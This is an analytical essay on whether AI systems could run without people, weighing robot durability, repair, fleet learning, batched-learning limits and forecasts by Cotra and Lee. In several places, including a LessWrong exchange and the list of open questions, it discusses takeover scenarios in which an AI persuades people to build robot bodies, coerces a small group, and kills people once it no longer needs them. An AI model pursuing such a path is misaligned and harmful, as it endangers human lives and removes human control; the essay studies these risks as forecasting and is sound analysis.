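That estimate combines two kinds of dependence, on power and on repairs. A server stops almost immediately without power, but it could run for months or years without a repair crew. An AI that needed people to repair its servers would therefore have much longer to find a substitute than one that needed people to keep the power on.

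Fix accepts that machines might "maybe" learn to sustain and copy themselves, but he sees no evidence that anything except aeons of evolution can design a body that does so. The best method he can suggest is to build an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years. Evolution did take that long, but it worked without foresight. Engineers can plan, measure and copy what already works, so we can infer little from the history of life about how long they would need. Fix's stronger argument is that no existing robot has self-repairing circuits or forages for its own energy. This supports the claim that AI isn't self-sufficient today, which Cotra doesn't dispute. But Fix also concludes that the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero", and that doesn't follow, because an AI could help to kill a great many people and then break down.

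The Scientific American essay that reports Lanier's argument about system crashes is mostly about robots' clumsiness. Its main evidence comes from the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots had to climb stairs, turn valves and saw a hole in a wall, and all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a stationary car. These results don't show how soon robots wear out, and the essay gives no figures for Lanier's claim that computers had hardly become more reliable.

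Even if he was right, most crashes stop one computer until it restarts, and many computers can restart automatically. To free a conquered humanity, a crash would have to stop nearly all the machines at once and keep them down long enough for people to act. A faulty update sent to every machine might do that, but we can learn very little about how likely that is from the average time between ordinary failures.

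In his conversation with Cotra, Lee contrasted a prototype that needs repairs after a few days with a human body, which can work for "10, 20, 30 years" in many settings if it gets the right inputs. He said a robot would not be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had seized up, however well it worked on the other days. Costs would fall fairly predictably as production rose, but Lee thinks reliability, as with Waymo's software, is much harder to forecast.

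Lee also suggested that steel and plastic may be the wrong materials. A cut finger heals because it is made of living cells, and nobody knows how to make anything like that with ordinary manufacturing. He compared the problem to flight. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The human hand might likewise always be better than machines at some tasks, though he said he wasn't sure.

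The comparison with birds also suggests a reply, since aeroplanes carry people across oceans even though they can't land on a branch. Similarly, an industry may not need fingers that heal if it can replace them cheaply. Lee said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra suggested that AI might also abandon steel and plastic. Highly capable systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had developed small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee thought that smart enough AI would probably work something out, but that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. His point about materials is therefore a reason to expect a delay, and he doesn't claim that it rules out self-sufficient AI.

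These arguments about how well machines last are separate from the claim that machines cannot in principle be agents or organisms. Hossaini, for example, contrasts self-maintaining organisms with machines that pursue goals people have set, but warns that engineers could create energy-seeking machines that reproduce.

### What robustness costs

A thing can be sturdy against one kind of trouble and helpless against another. Kitano's 2007 paper makes this explicit by defining robustness for a particular function and a particular set of disturbances. If the disturbances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the definition amounts to

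R = ψ(p₁)D(p₁) + ψ(p₂)D(p₂) + …

where ψ is the probability of each disturbance and D is the share of normal performance that the system keeps, or zero if it fails. A cell whose ATP production falls by 20% keeps a share of 0.8.

Suppose sturdiness is scored as the share of disturbances after which a person or robot can still work, and that nine disturbances in ten are cuts to the hand and the tenth is an hour without air. A person who can work with a cut but dies without air scores 0.9, while a robot that needs no air but stops when a cut severs a cable scores 0.1. On the Moon, where there is no air, the robot would probably score higher than the person. People who say that bodies are sturdier than machines are usually thinking of the conditions in which bodies evolved.

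Kitano also argues that protection against some disturbances creates weakness against others. His example is a modern airliner, which can cope with turbulence and most component failures but depends entirely on electrical control, so a total power failure would be catastrophic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was far less robust overall, but it had no electrical system that could fail. Similarly, a feedback circuit that suppresses slow disturbances becomes more sensitive to some faster ones.

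Robustness also leaves bodies with weaknesses. *Biological robustness* treats diabetes, cancer and HIV infection as diseases that expose the weak points of a robust system. Tumours can be robust too, because their unstable chromosomes make the cells vary, so some are likely to survive any given drug. In *Cancer as a robust system* (2004), Kitano adds that robust systems tend to lose function gradually when damaged, but can fail catastrophically if something interferes with the mechanisms that protect them.

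He later qualified the idea in *Violations of robustness trade-offs* (2010), which argues that such trade-offs may hold only once a system is close to its best possible design. If that also applies to machines, engineers could make robots sturdier for some time without giving up much else, because today's designs still have plenty of room for improvement.

Good protection can also make the protected part worse, as Frank (2007) showed with a mathematical model in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*. Once a repair mechanism shields a trait from disturbances, small defects in that trait do less harm, so natural selection acts less strongly against them. The trait often evolves into a version that takes fewer resources but performs less well, and the organism comes to depend more heavily on the repairs.

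The upkeep takes a lot of energy and is almost impossible to pause. Protein turnover alone accounts for about 20% of the energy a resting person uses. You can switch a robot off and leave it in a dry warehouse for a year, but a person without oxygen dies within minutes. Some microscopic animals that live in water, such as tardigrades, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later when they get wet.

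The body's repair system eventually declines, partly because of senescent cells, which are damaged cells that stay in the tissue and cause inflammation. Karin, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) found in *Senescent cell turnover slows with age* that young mice clear half of these cells within days, while old mice take weeks. In their mathematical model, an animal dies when its load of senescent cells crosses a threshold. The model reproduces the exponential rise in the risk of death with age, known as the Gompertz law, in both mice and people. The researchers measured clearance rates only in mice, so the explanation for human ageing is less certain.

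When a machine's technician grows old, a new one can take over, and standard parts fit any machine of the same model. Surgeons can transplant a kidney or fit an artificial hip, but the immune system attacks foreign tissue, and nobody can replace a worn-out brain. When an electrician dies after forty years in the trade, most of that skill is lost, while an AI system's skills are stored in files that another computer can load.

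### Comparing populations

An AI system needn't depend on any particular machine, though arguments about durability usually compare one robot with one person. Suppose a program needs 100 servers, and each is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. With exactly 100 servers, all of them are working only about 37% of the time. With five spares, at least 100 are working about 99.9% of the time, even though no individual server is more reliable.

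That calculation assumes that somebody repairs or replaces failed servers, because spares only delay the effects of wear. If the servers last six years on average and their ages are mixed, a group of 105 loses one about every three weeks. Without replacements, it would use up its five spares in less than four months.

Lee accepted that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But he thinks it would need vastly more, because the work is spread over so many places and somebody has to be there to do it, whether at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space with a fibre-optic cable. Ten million such robots would have ten million breakdowns a week.

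Human populations last because enough children are born to replace the people who die. Kitano notes that mammals are individually robust but need a lot of resources, while bacteria have simpler defences and survive as a population by reproducing quickly with few resources. Both strategies have worked. Robots therefore wouldn't need skin that heals if replacements were cheap and plentiful enough, but at the moment they are neither.

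Living populations also benefit from variation, which extra copies don't provide. People differ in their genes and immune systems, so a disease that kills one person may spare another. A thousand servers running the same software have the same bugs, so they can all fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Edelman and Gally include populations among the levels at which degeneracy occurs. An AI population could imitate this by running different software on different hardware, but it would then need more kinds of spare parts and more factories to make them.

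## The case that infrastructure and automated repair can close the gap

People who think machines could overcome both limits usually consider a whole industry rather than a single robot. Even if one robot takes a long time to learn to rewire a pump, engineers can copy the skill to every robot of the same design. A robot doesn't need to heal if another robot can replace its broken arm. People also depend on infrastructure, such as farms, hospitals and tools, so this dependence is not a special weakness of machines. Living things maintain and copy themselves, so the laws of physics must allow it. Because firms can make money by automating each step in the production of AI, they will try to automate them all. If all of this is right, an industry of machines that learn slowly and wear out could still run without people.

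### Copied skills and replaceable parts

Copying skills is the easiest part of this case to defend, because software can already be copied. If a robot needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn a trade that a person learns in 1,000, training 10,000 robots takes 10,000 hours in total, or one hour each, while training 10,000 people takes ten million. Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's "Thinkism", quotes a similar example from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in which education improves only the person who receives it, but an AI that became 10% better at earning money could be copied to replace every other AI on the same hardware.

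The first robot still has to practice for the full 10,000 hours, unless many robots can share the practice. The copies may perform less well than the original, because a new gripper and a worn one respond differently to the same command.

People have long kept machines going by replacing parts, but it is less certain that machines could do the replacing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots. On an assembly line, though, every part is new and arrives in the same position. A repairer has to find which part has failed and may have to free it from rust or bent metal, so it is an extrapolation to infer that robots could do repairs from their use in assembly.

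### Anissimov's reply to Kelly

Kelly had objected that experiments take calendar time. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov asked how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion and how quickly it can gather that evidence.

He thinks a smarter mind might need less evidence than we suppose. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew one until 1783. In a study he cites, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. A smarter mind might similarly learn from ten experiments what would take us a thousand.

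The balloon is a good example of people overlooking what they could already do, as biologists did for 25 years with CRISPR. The portrait is weaker evidence because the participants had presumably seen Napoleon many times, so they needed only a few pixels to recognize a face they knew. An AI could be equally quick in a chip factory only if it had already learned a great deal about similar work.

Anissimov lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. His example of running many at once is a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This screens a long list of candidates quickly, but it doesn't shorten a series of trials that must follow one another. Choosing better experiments could help more there, perhaps by cutting five rounds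 to two.

Smaller experiments can also be faster. Anissimov imagines dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Miniature experiments suit physics better than the trades, because a robot that has to lift a full-sized turbine will learn little from lifting a microscopic one.

Anissimov also points to the Second World War, when radar, jets, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years. Engineers had begun work on radar and jets before the war, and he admits that his estimate of a three- or fourfold speed-up is subjective. Still, this suggests that more money, more researchers and harder work can produce new machines much sooner, even though cells and metals behave as they always did. An AI that could copy itself thousands of times could supply the researchers.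 Anissimov accepts that physical tests would still have to confirm its models, and he gives no date. His reply shows that the calendar time needed for research is less fixed than Kelly suggested, but it doesn't establish how much that time could be shortened.

### Robots of flesh

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued that AI systems would be committing suicide if they killed the people who supply their electricity. A commenter replied that people are "basically just fleshy robots" who manage their own maintenance and reproduction. A clever enough AI could persuade people to build it a general-purpose robot body. Copies of the AI could then operate such bodies and work on maintenance, power generation and a factory for more robots. The AI would kill people only once it could do without them.

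People are proof that a physical system can do every kind of manual work, keep itself in repair and make more of itself. That doesn't prove that engineers can build such a system out of motors and chips, or show when they might. The poster answered that the best existing examples of automation, such as "lights out" factories that run without workers, all operate in highly controlled settings. But the poster also expected AI to stop needing people eventually, so the two sides still disagreed about how long that would take and whether AI would then want to harm anyone. Another commenter remarked that Uber had needed drivers while it was trying to develop driverless cars.

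People depend on infrastructure too. Most people alive today would die without farms, and many would die without hospitals. But people run the farms and hospitals, so humanity as a whole supplies its own needs, while machines depend on people. People can also fall back on simpler tools. Our ancestors lived without electricity, and some people could do so again, although far fewer than eight billion. But nobody can make an advanced chip in a village workshop. An AI industry that maintained itself would depend on infrastructure much as people do, but would have less to fall back on.

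### Why firms might automate the whole chain

Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself quickly because it faces less regulation than many consumer industries and its managers like new technology. If suppliers of chips or power were slow to follow, AI companies could go into those businesses themselves. If AI takes several more years to gain the necessary skills, she thinks earlier systems will already have automated much of the supply chain, so the newest ones would fit in easily.

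The motive to automate is real, but it may be weaker at some steps than at others. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee doubted that chip factories would gain much from removing their remaining workers. He thought that most routine tasks there were probably automated already, and that people stay on partly to fix the machines. Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, is preparing to produce. Automation could help firms build more factories and put them in countries that lack trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle to building them was the need for expertise that is hard to write down.

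He asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answered that firms would by then have trained AI on those workers' jobs, because doing so would be profitable, and that otherwise the AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. If it had to learn after people had gone, it would have to do so before its existing chips wore out.

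Firms also profit from producing cheaply, and a factory with a few people in it can be very cheap to run. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised robots and hire a person for the rest. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher who worked on large robot models at DeepMind, similarly argues in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that robots are far more likely to work with people than to replace them entirely.

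In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. In farming, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle in the fields. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could barely keep a sector going by themselves. An industry could go from 50% automated to 99% without reaching adequacy if people still did something vital.

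Clara Collier, who led the conversation, pointed out that firms have less reason to automate obscure suppliers far up the chain. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would address this. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material, and she expects robots to learn physical tasks in a similar way. If they do, firms won't need a separate business case for automating each task. Nobody has yet shown that robots can learn as wide a range of physical skills as language models did verbal ones, so this part of her case is also an extrapolation.

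### Poor minds or poor bodies

According to Denain and Rivière, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Cotra thinks these robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as driverless cars once were.

Remote operation partly supports her view. If a person can fold a towel by steering a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that task, and it lacks the skill. Denain and Rivière add that better software has often made up for limited hardware, as when Physical Intelligence's robots did precise work with simple grippers.

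Robots may also begin to improve their own skills. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, software from NVIDIA researchers that has physical robots run the same cycle of autonomous experiments that AI agents run on computers. He calls it a crude version of self-improvement. Cotra goes much further in *Planned Obsolescence*, predicting that once AI has taken over AI research, it will produce systems that learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from orders of magnitude less data.

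For finer work, robots' hands may be the problem after all. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee said that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which today's robots can't match. Collier recalled the roboticist Rodney Brooks arguing in an essay that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't train robots on such recordings. She had also heard the reply that robots could rely on different senses, as driverless cars add radar and lasers to their cameras.

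A better mind would do less for durability, since the motor in a robot's elbow wears out whoever is steering it.

### Machines like bacteria

Cotra doesn't think everything depends on robots, and imagines that an AI civilisation's code might eventually run inside microscopic machines like bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If each machine copied itself every three hours and never ran short of material or energy, one would become about a trillion in five days, so no single machine would need to last long.

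Bacteria prove that such copying is possible, but they don't run AI models, so engineers would have to add capabilities not found in nature. Kelly's objection is also strongest here, because new biology takes many rounds of laboratory work on living cells. Lee's worries about hands and elbows wouldn't apply to machines of this kind, but developing them would require more slow experiments.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how quickly AI far smarter than any person could discover radically new technology. Lee guessed that it would take decades, while Cotra found it hard to be confident that this route was very unlikely. Neither had much evidence, since nobody has observed such an intelligence at work.

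### The two forecasts

The table shows the chances that Cotra and Lee gave self-sufficient AI in 2026. Cotra's figure for the end of that year comes from a separate set of predictions in Planned Obsolescence.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 2.5% | no figure |
| Within ten years | more than 50% | under 10% |
| Within twenty years | more than 50% | under 10% |
| Median | under ten years | fifty years |
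| Never | no figure | 10 to 20% |

Lee gives self-sufficient AI an 80 to 90% chance of arriving eventually, which makes him less sceptical than he first appears. His figures imply a more than 40% chance that it will arrive between twenty and fifty years from now. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how quickly it will arrive.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expects AI to outdo the best human experts at anything a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. AI could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two those robots might do all the work needed to make more AI. She was very uncertain how hard this would be, but thought that large models and plentiful data were already helping robotics as they had helped language. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that those who predict very fast progress in robotics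 after powerful AI never specify exactly which problems have to be solved.

Lee expects the manufacturing alone to take longer. He allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots, and he doesn't think anyone is close to the prototype. Denain and Rivière found it plausible that, if demand for robots suddenly surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers would be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At a steady ten million a year, it would take another decade to make 100 million.

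Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion, and they mostly left out robots that build robots. Cotra's ten years look optimistic if AI needs 100 million humanoids and people have to make them all, but less optimistic if robots soon take over the work or AI needs far fewer humanoids. In the scenario behind her 2.5% for 2026, an AI better than any human expert quickly learns to survive with about 10,000 humanoids and whatever other machines it can repurpose.

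Lee and Cotra would change their forecasts on similar evidence. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If robotics advanced rapidly but firms made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential. Cotra would also look at progress in specialised robots. She wants somebody to map the whole chain of AI production and work out how many people it could lose without stopping.

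Their disagreement, and the wider one between people who share their views, comes down to these questions:

1. When many robots pool their experience, do they learn new skills much sooner than one robot could, or do they mostly collect more of the same?
2. How many physical trials can simulation and reasoning replace? Anissimov expects a great many, while Goldberg doubts that simulation can teach robots to handle objects.
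3. How long do robots and computers keep working, compared with people who do similar jobs?
4. Can machines find and replace failed parts in mines and crawl spaces, or only in places designed for them?
5. How many people does the AI industry need, how soon could that number fall to zero, and how fast could the industry then grow? Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today.
6. Does the number have to reach zero before AI can control the world? Cotra thinks that once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a takeover might need only a small group of people whom the AI had coerced or won over.

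## Can many robots learning at once make up for slow experience?

Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by age eighteen. If 10,000 robots each work 20 hours a day and pool what they record, they gather 200,000 hours of parallel experience daily, nearly twice that total. A fleet of that size is plausible, since manufacturers built more than 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though few were of much use.

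The same arithmetic makes Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap look easier to close. Counted as unbroken reading and viewing time, the gap is 876 million hours. The fleet of 10,000 robots would gather that many hours in about 12 years, and a million robots would take about 44 days.

Fleets are especially good at finding rare events. When driving software handles 99.99% of situations, one car needs almost 70 days to run into ten failures, while a thousand cars need less than two hours. But if the failures happen only on icy roads, even a thousand cars won't find them until winter comes or the cars drive somewhere colder.

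Some hours of experience teach a robot more than others, but adding up the hours counts them all equally. A million robots folding the same towel on the same table for 44 days would all learn nearly the same thing, and none would learn to rewire a pump. A fleet has to do varied work in varied places to learn as much as its total hours suggest.

### Trials that have to wait for one another

A fleet can't shorten a series of trials in which each depends on the result of the last. If robots need k such trials and each lasts a time d, the total time T obeys

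T ≥ k × d

however many robots there are. Any time spent retraining the model between trials comes on top.

This limit hardly matters for learning to grasp a cup. An attempt takes perhaps ten seconds, so even a thousand attempts in a row take less than three hours. It matters a great deal for learning how a bearing wears, because a good bearing may run for years. If an engineer waits five years for the bearings to wear before trying another grease, three trials take 15 years.

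Running a thousand bearings side by side would show how much their lifetimes vary, but each would still take years to wear out. Running all thousand for two days would add up to more than five years of use but reveal almost nothing about a bearing's fifth year. Engineers can shorten d by overloading bearings on a test rig until they wear out in weeks. They then have to assume that bearings wear the same way under a normal load, which only the slow test can confirm.

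### How few rounds are enough

A fleet can also try to reduce k, the number of rounds, by testing many ideas in each one. Mathematicians have worked out how small k can be for some idealised problems. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. A robot choosing among twenty ways to grip a handle faces roughly this problem. The learner's regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

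Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, studied a learner that sees its results only at the end of each batch of choices, as when doctors treat one group of patients before designing the next trial. Their method tries all the remaining options equally often in each batch and then drops any that have done clearly worse. In the last batch it uses only the option with the best average. With T choices in M batches, the regret grows roughly as

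T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

while a learner that sees every result before its next choice can keep it to about T^(1/2).

For a million choices, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a single batch gives about 1,000 times as much regret as learning after every choice. Two batches give about ten times as much, three give 2.7 times and five give 1.25 times. The number of batches a learner needs grows extremely slowly, as log log T, and Gao and colleagues proved that no method can succeed with far fewer. If 10,000 robots made the million attempts in five batches, at ten seconds per attempt, the attempts would take about 17 minutes, plus four pauses between batches to share results.

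These figures describe the worst case over problems of every difficulty. If the gap between the best option and the others is fixed, the learner needs about log T batches for T choices, or about 14 for a million choices, up to a constant factor. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that using more batches than a fixed multiple of log T improves the expected regret by at most a constant factor. Doctors often have far fewer rounds than that, according to *Batched bandit problems* (2015), so working in batches makes their results somewhat worse.

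Regret also includes losses from poor choices made while learning. An AI judged only on its final choice of grip could test all twenty thoroughly in one round. An industry with a fixed list of greases could likewise test them all at once and have its answer in five years. It would need another round only if the results suggested a grease that wasn't on the list.

Long tasks are harder, because a learner has to get the early steps right before it can practise the later ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can make a large number of attempts, N, in each round but can change its strategy only between rounds. They proved that for some tasks of H steps, the number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to

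H / log_m(N × H)

where m is the number of features the learner uses to describe a situation and an action. Because N is inside the logarithm, a much larger fleet saves only a few rounds.

Suppose, for example, that a lock has 30 dials with ten settings each, and each dial frees the next only when it is set correctly. If a million robots guess at random, about 100,000 get past the first dial, 10,000 get past the second, and only one gets past the sixth. That robot shares its six settings, the fleet starts the next round at the seventh dial, and the lock opens after about five rounds. Ten million robots would get through about seven dials per round, so they would still need five rounds. Opening the lock in a single round would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

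One robot that learned from every attempt would need fewer than 300 attempts, because it could work out one dial at a time. The fleet makes about five million. If an attempt takes a minute, the fleet finishes only a few hours sooner. If an attempt takes a year, the fleet finishes in five years, while the single robot may need more than 250. So a fleet can save a great deal of time by making many attempts that mostly fail, but it can't reduce the five rounds to one.

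Huang and colleagues note that this limit could fall if the learner could start from any stage of the task. Robots often can, since somebody can put a half-packed box in front of them or show them how to finish it. Starting at a later stage is harder when nobody has reached it. In medicine, patients may refuse to continue if the first stage of a treatment fails, so doctors learn little about the second. A new way of making chips could raise the same difficulty. If a silicon wafer took three months to pass through the factory, five rounds would take at least 15 months, even with a million robots working there.

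### What robot fleets have learned so far

Robotics companies have begun to test pooled learning on real machines. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots from AgiBot, which employs most of the researchers. The robots practised eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. They started with a shared policy trained on demonstrations and earlier attempts. As they worked, a central computer updated the policy with results from all the robots and sent out new versions. People took over when a robot needed correcting, and the computer used those corrections in its updates too.

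In four hours, the fleet gathered about 60 hours of experience. Its average score on the four longest tasks, which take three to five minutes each, rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Its average over all eight tasks reached 0.95. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for each step of the long tasks, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean the robots made 91% of the drinks without a mistake.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether larger fleets learn more, using up to 96 AgiBot robots. In the task that used all 96, the robots had to put a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into the right places in a box and close the lid. People first taught the robots with demonstrations and corrections, which brought the success rate to 79.2%. The robots then practised without further corrections.

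Whenever a robot failed, the training program took up to three seconds of what the robot had seen shortly before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done next, so one robot's success could correct another's mistake. In a fleet of 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

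With 96 robots, the rate reached 98.3%. With eight, the policy ended up worse than it had started, perhaps because there were too few robots for some to succeed in enough of the situations where others failed. The researchers tested the policies on two robots that weren't used in training, so the skill carried over to other machines of the same model.

Every robot had the same practice time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much experience as 16. The result supports the main claim for parallel learning, that a larger fleet can learn more in the same calendar time. It doesn't show whether 16 robots would have done equally well with six times as much practice. The final success rate comes from 118 successes in 120 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 94% and 99.5%. That is still well below the 99.99% that made driverless cars so slow to develop.

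The researchers also varied how often the robots received a new policy. Of the intervals they tried with 16 robots, updating every 500 training steps worked best. Success fell to 80% when they updated less often, every 1,500 steps, and to 75% when they updated more often, every 100.

People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure, put the objects back and repair the hardware. A fleet twice as large needs about twice as much of this work, unless robots learn to do it themselves. Local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average in the 96-robot run, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time because the other robots carried on.

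These fleets improved at tasks that people had already shown them, but they didn't work out a new trade or a way to do something that nobody knew how to do. So there is good evidence that learning in parallel makes robots more reliable at known skills, but little evidence that it lets them discover new ones.

### Borrowing experience from people

Robots can also learn from recordings of people. Generalist, a robotics company, gives people low-cost wearable devices that record what they do with their hands in homes, warehouses and factories. The recordings include movements as well as pictures, so they supply much of what Goldberg found missing from internet video.

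Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a robot foundation model trained on 270,000 hours of such data. The company was then adding more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to collect 876 million hours. A million people wearing the devices for eight hours a day would collect that much in less than four months.

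Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and then adapted them to 16 sets of tasks. Each doubling of the initial training data cut the error in predicting the next movement by about the same percentage. The company found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume. But success rates were highest when it also used more than 550 hours of data from the tasks themselves.

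By April 2026, when Generalist announced GEN-1, the data had grown to half a million hours, none of it from robots. The company then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data, and reported success rates of 99% at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining 19%.

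The jump from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence that robots can use experience from human hands, since the main difference between those two models was the pretraining. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but it also had better training methods and learned partly from its own practice, so the extra data explains only some of its lead. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried, and that some jobs would need higher success rates.

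In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that the company's next model could attempt a new task after a single demonstration of three to twelve seconds. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. The model holds the demonstration in its 30-second memory, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change. When the company adjusted the weights slightly using five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the success rate rose to 83%.

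Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, which seems fair. GEN-1.5 had been training on the company's recordings for more than eight months, and its five minutes of adaptation changed the weights by less than 0.15%. It is unclear how well the model would learn a movement unlike anything in those recordings.

Its one-shot skill is also temporary, because the model doesn't store what it learns from the demonstration, according to Harvey (2026) in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, a news report in eWeek. One solution is to save skills outside the model. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a robot's tools and had it turn a few demonstrations into written procedures. It kept these in a library and reused them. Their system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on a standard set of tasks, but those tasks were simulated. Such a library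 would be as easy to copy to other robots as any other file.

The GEN figures all come from Generalist, which sells access to its models. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and two universities found a similar trend with a different method in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They used software to estimate hand positions in 20,854 hours of video, most of it from cameras that people wore on their heads. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video, then adapted each model with robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task.

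The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The tasks were difficult and included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Each doubling of the data lowered the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount. This trend showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested, but it can't continue indefinitely because an error can't fall below zero.

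This partly answers Goldberg, who thinks programs track hands in video too inaccurately for reliable learning. Zheng and colleagues agree that their estimates are noisy, but training on them still helped, and training on more of them helped more. However, the scores again include partial credit, and most come from ten attempts by each of two trained models. A robot that completes 71% of a task on average may have learned a great deal but still not finish tasks often enough to be useful in a hospital.

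They also tried teaching the model two new skills with one robot demonstration each. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. But it also had 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each of three kinds of bottle. Before that, it had trained on about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar things at matching tables. Models without that matched training, or without the large collection of video, failed. In these tests, human experience replaced most of the robot's own practice, but the robot still needed a little to learn how to do with its own hands what it had seen people do.

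### Where more data stops helping

Some tasks demand more accuracy than a robot can learn by collecting data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole, and varied the gap between the two from 10 mm down to 4 mm. They also had it stack thin blocks and roll a ball to a target. For a given success rate, the number of demonstrations N that the arm needed followed the formula

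log N = m/(P − c) + n

Here P is the tolerance the task allows, and m and n are constants fitted to the results. The limit c is the finest tolerance the system could ever reach by adding data.

As P approaches c, the fraction m/(P − c) grows without bound. This term is the logarithm of a multiplier on the necessary data, so halving the distance between P and c doubles the term and squares the multiplier. If the multiplier is 100 at some distance, it is 10,000 at half that distance and 100 million at a quarter. Each hundredfold increase in the fleet would therefore improve accuracy less than the one before.

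For the peg, c was 2.35 mm with the camera on the arm's wrist and 3.85 mm without it. It fell to 1.27 mm when the researchers used demonstrations in which the arm inserted the peg in one attempt, without correcting its alignment at the entrance. The demonstrator that worked this way failed about half the time at a 5 mm gap, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to imitate.

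If physical robots follow the same law, a million of them with poor cameras will share the same limit, and one engineer with a better camera may improve them more than adding another million robots. Xu and colleagues studied only imitation in simulation, so the law may not hold for robots that practise and learn from their results. Engineers have also long built accurate machines by calculating how they will move, without relying on learning from data, and a robot that needs to place something very precisely could use one of those.

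### Do machines still need more experience than people?

The argument that slow learning could keep AI from dominating the world assumes that machines need more experience than people to learn the same skill. To test this assumption, we have to separate pretraining, the broad experience a learner has before it starts a task, from adaptation, its experience of the task itself.

| Learner | Before the task | For the task | Result |
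|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | half a million hours, all from people | about one hour of robot data | 99% on selected tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | over eight months of training on such data | one demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | the same | five minutes of data | 83% |
| EgoScale, folding a shirt | 20,854 hours of video, 54 hours of matched data | one robot and 100 human demonstrations | 0.88 |

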